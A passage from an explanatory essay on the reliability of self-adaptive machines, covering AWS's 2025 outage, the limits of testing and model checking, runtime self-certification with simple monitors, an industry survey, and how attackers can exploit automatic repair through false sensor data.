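- The program that manages the physical servers had lost touch with many of them and tried to renew contact with all of them at once. The work took so long that renewals expired before it was complete, and the program put them back in the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program.
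- New servers entered service before their network settings had arrived, so some health checks failed although the equipment behind them was healthy. The software kept removing healthy machines and putting them back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic response that took even more capacity out of service. Engineers switched this response off at 9:36 a.m.
- The software for a data-analysis service tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. No replacements could start, so the half-finished repairs left some customers' systems unusable, in some cases until the early hours of 21 October.
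- The customer support site was designed to bypass an account database that failed to answer. The database did answer, but wrongly, so the bypass stayed off and legitimate customers could not get in.

Amazon wrote this account itself, but it is detailed and unflattering. The company disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the error and add safeguards. It also decided to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove at once.

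Limiting how many servers the software may remove makes sense because reports that most of a system has failed are often wrong. Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 60, and health checks wrongly report 70 as broken. Without a limit, the software removes all 70 and the service collapses. If it may remove only 20, then 80 remain and customers notice nothing. If the 70 servers really are broken, the limit does little extra harm, because the other 30 could not have carried the load anyway. The limit does the most harm when more than 20 servers are broken but the rest could still carry the load. With 30 broken servers, for example, 10 of them would stay in use among the remaining 80, and one request in eight would fail until someone intervened.

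### Why testing runs out

The Remote Agent team tested their software on ordinary scenarios and then on variations of them. They found 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months, mostly on fast, simplified simulators. A single run on the most realistic testbeds took hours or days, so they used those only for normal scenarios and some tests of timing and performance.

Timing adds to the enormous number of possible situations, as faults and surroundings do. If two tasks have 20 steps each, the computer can interleave those steps in about 138 billion orders, and testers usually cannot control which order occurs. A model checker can cover all of them because many orders lead to the same state. The two tasks have only 21 × 21 = 441 possible combinations of positions, though the values of shared data multiply this number.

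Rare failures are also hard to rule out by experience. Fisher, Collins and colleagues note in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that aviation typically requires a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from flight experience alone, an aircraft would have to fly without such a failure for about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years.

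Fisher and colleagues add that regulators usually assume a machine's hazards are finite, can be identified by engineers beforehand, and will not change during its life. An autonomous machine may violate all three assumptions. Vassev and Hinchey, in *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, hold that a model checker cannot verify unforeseen behaviour, because someone has to put the behaviour into the model. They suggest simulating randomly generated conditions, which can reveal some unforeseen behaviour.

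### Searching through simulated faults

Lindsey and Pecheur describe Livingstone PathFinder, a tool that tests the diagnostic program Livingstone by combining simulation with the systematic search of a model checker. Engineers specify commands and possible faults. The tool runs the real program on a simulated machine, introduces a fault and compares the program's diagnosis with that fault. It saves each state so that it can return to it and try another fault. If three commands run in a fixed order and one of two faults can occur at any point, there are eight possible sequences, and the tool runs them all.

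Lindsey and Pecheur applied it to a 535-component model of the propulsion system of the X-34 space vehicle. They first used 30 scenarios derived from those that Livingstone's testers had written, and found no wrong diagnoses. A generated search through more than 10,000 states then found five. In one of them, a valve stuck open after a command to close. Livingstone detected a problem, but its four leading explanations attributed it to the switch that reports the valve's position. A machine acting on this diagnosis might ignore the switch while helium kept flowing into a propellant tank.

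A diagnosis from Livingstone counted as wrong only if every explanation in it included a fault that had not occurred. Stricter comparisons produced too many irrelevant reports, often about faults that did no harm because the machine was not using the component. However, under the looser rule, a diagnosis of "no fault" always passes, even when Livingstone has failed to detect something dangerous.

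The search gives reliable results only for the sequences it covers, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of faults. With 50 commands and 100 possible faults, there are 5,100 sequences with one fault and about 13 million with two. If each sequence added a single new state, the tool would need three months to cover the two-fault sequences at its top speed of 100 states a minute.

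A second limit is that the simulated machine used the same model as the diagnostic program. Sharing the model took little effort and helped to isolate errors in the reasoning, but it meant that the simulation could not reveal errors in the model, which Lindsey and Pecheur call a main source of problems. They were considering more realistic simulators, which are slower and may not be able to return to a saved state.

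### Verifying how the machine decides

Fisher and colleagues want to avoid checking every physical situation by verifying the program that makes the decisions. They propose a separate "agent" that uses explicit rules to choose actions based on its beliefs about the machine and its surroundings. If a decision depends on ten beliefs that are each true or false, there are 1,024 combinations to check, however many physical situations could produce them. A model checker can let subsystems fail at any moment in the model and check whether the agent always responds safely.

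Their example is a drone that must report its status to the ground at least once a second. The drone's description of itself includes the rule that the antenna is working if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When sensors detect damage to the antenna, the agent can look for another way to send the reports. If there is none, the drone lands.

Engineers have to read such rules carefully, even in an example this small. In the paper, a monitor infers from the damage that the drone can no longer send, but strictly the rule implies only that the drone has lost at least one of the two abilities. If it can still send, it meets the requirement and need not land. However, Fisher and colleagues do leave it to the agent to check whether it can still send.

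Such a proof guarantees that the agent chooses the right action given its beliefs, but not that those beliefs are true. If nothing detects the damaged antenna, the agent will correctly follow the rule for a healthy drone. The proof also assumes that the computer executes the agent's decisions, which a deadlock like Remote Agent's would prevent. Finally, the proof needs rules that a checker can read. An agent built on a language model has no such rules, and Fisher and colleagues make an exception for machine learning.

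### Checking the limits during operation

An approved machine can still wear out or meet conditions that its engineers never considered. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose self-certification, in which the machine keeps checking whether it is still within the limits a regulator approved. It cannot approve itself for new conditions. If it is about to leave those limits, it should prevent the problem from getting worse.

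The machine needs two descriptions for this: a safety model, which contains the limits and assumptions from its original approval, and a self-model, which describes its parts and how they should behave. For example, the self-model might specify that a sensor delivers 20 readings a second. If the rate drops to 10, the agent can ignore the sensor, use others, change the task or inform a person. Wrong readings that arrive on time are harder to catch, and catching them requires the self-model to also describe what plausible data look like.

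The guarantee covers only assumptions that someone wrote down. Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to extract these from safety documents by hand at first, because the documents are long and informal. Their paper presents an architecture but no experiments, so it doesn't show how many important assumptions this process would miss.

*Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that developers of self-adaptive robots often rely on intuition and experience with similar systems to identify what is uncertain. The researchers used language models to suggest further uncertainties and evaluated the suggestions with input from practitioners. This may add to the list of known uncertainties, but someone still has to decide which suggestions matter and how the robot could monitor them.

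The regress has to end somewhere, and Fisher and colleagues suggest a practical way to end it, with a monitor that compares a few measurements with a few limits. Such a monitor is much simpler than the system it watches, so engineers can often verify it when they cannot verify the system. The command that could switch off Remote Agent and the small switching program in the Simplex design follow the same principle. The monitor works if its measurements are correct, nothing prevents it from acting, and the system has a safe state to go to.

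Bellman and colleagues propose separating critical tasks from those in which the machine may experiment, to keep faults from spreading. For instance, a rover could learn new ways to sort its photographs while conventional software controlled its power supply. If the separation holds, designers can give the same guarantees for the critical tasks as in an ordinary machine. They would also have to show that the machine can put itself into a safe state and always keeps enough energy and computing power for its essential functions.

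### What companies use it for

*Self-Adaptation in Industry* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who build and run software about their use of self-adaptation. The researchers invited 355 practitioners between November 2020 and July 2022 and received 184 valid responses. Of the respondents, 100 (54 per cent) had worked with self-adaptive systems. They were recruited through the researchers' own professional networks, so this share is weak evidence of how common self-adaptation is across industry.

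Most of the uses were more modest than a spacecraft that repairs itself. Of the 86 respondents who described the kind of adaptation, 33 mentioned automatic scaling, which adds or removes computers as demand changes, and 28 mentioned automatic tuning of settings. Respondents mainly wanted to improve performance and automate tasks. Their main business motives were satisfying users and cutting costs, followed by reducing risk.

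Reliability was still an important benefit. Of the 92 respondents who described benefits, 21 named robustness and 8 availability, while 25 named lower costs. One respondent praised a system in which "one node dies, a new one is spawned without manual intervention". AWS's software for the data-analysis service tried this kind of repair during the outage, when no new machines could start.

The survey also suggests that many companies keep people involved. Twenty-two respondents described systems that only monitor and analyse, and Weyns and colleagues think that people may carry out the remaining steps. This would limit the damage from a faulty repair program but slow the response. These companies may distrust automatic changes, or they may simply not have automated the rest yet.

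### When someone wants the machine to fail

The probabilities given so far are for accidents. An attacker can deliberately and repeatedly create the rare combination of conditions that the designers considered too unlikely to matter. Vassev and Hinchey say that being adaptive definitely makes autonomous systems more vulnerable to attack. They consider the risk especially high if the attacker knows the settings that govern the adaptation. In their example, a system adapts by opening an additional communication channel through its firewall, which gives an attacker a way in. They support this claim with reasoning rather than tests, in a position paper.

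An attacker can exploit self-management by feeding the machine false data. The data can hide a real problem, so that the machine carries on when it should stop, or simulate a problem, so that the machine's own repair program does the damage. In the second case, the attacker doesn't need to control the machine. For example, if a service automatically removes servers that fail health checks, anyone who can make healthy servers fail the checks can shut down the service.

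An attacker who knows an alarm threshold can stay below it. Suppose a drone's software raises an alarm if its measured position shifts in one second by over 5 metres more than its speed explains. False position signals that drift by 1 metre a second would never trigger the alarm, but would put the drone 300 metres off course in five minutes. Checking the measured position against a different kind of sensor, such as a camera that recognises landmarks, could reveal the growing difference.

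Additional sensors also protect less well against attacks than against accidents. If the software trusts the readings that agree, an attacker who controls two of three thermometers can choose the temperature it accepts. To outvote *f* false sensors, a machine needs at least 2*f* + 1 sensors, and its designers need reason to believe that an attacker cannot control more than *f*. If all three thermometers send their data over the same network, an attacker may be able to falsify every reading by breaking into that network.

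Some attacks need no computer skills. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the hoods of driverless taxis, and the cars stopped and stayed put. Stopping was the intended fallback when something unexplained appeared on the car. The cars could be designed to drive on instead, but the object might be a person, as it briefly was in the Cruise accident. For a better remedy, the cars would have to distinguish a cone from a person, or someone would have to reach them quickly. Stopping in a busy lane is also too harmful for a fallback that anyone can trigger, since it may be used often.

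Vassev and Hinchey suggest encrypting the knowledge that controls the adaptation and requiring every program to identify itself. This would make it harder to learn the machine's settings or send it forged messages. However, it would not stop a genuine sensor from sending a misleading reading, for example if someone holds a heater next to a thermometer. Vassev and Hinchey also want to prevent the machine from changing anything that affects safety beyond fixed limits unless a person agrees. That would contain the damage even from an attack that manipulates the sensor readings.

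Few experiments have tested such defences in physical machines. ActFovea's check for frozen camera images should also expose an attacker who replays old images, but not one who adjusts the images to match the robot's movements.

Medical implants are the hardest case, because it may be unsafe either to stop the device or to keep it running. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a recall of more than 400,000 implanted pacemakers because an attacker could have changed their commands to drain the battery or pace the heart wrongly. In June 2019, the manufacturer Medtronic recalled insulin pumps because of similar risks. Strict access controls would make such attacks harder, but they could also delay doctors who need access to the device in an emergency.

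Bellman and colleagues suggest a few simple rules that an implant could use to recognise an abnormal pattern of commands, go into a safe mode and alert someone. A pacemaker's safe mode would have to maintain a rhythm that the patient can tolerate until help arrives, because the device cannot simply turn off. The patient would also have to be able to tolerate safe mode repeatedly, because an attacker who knows the rules can trigger it deliberately by sending abnormal commands.
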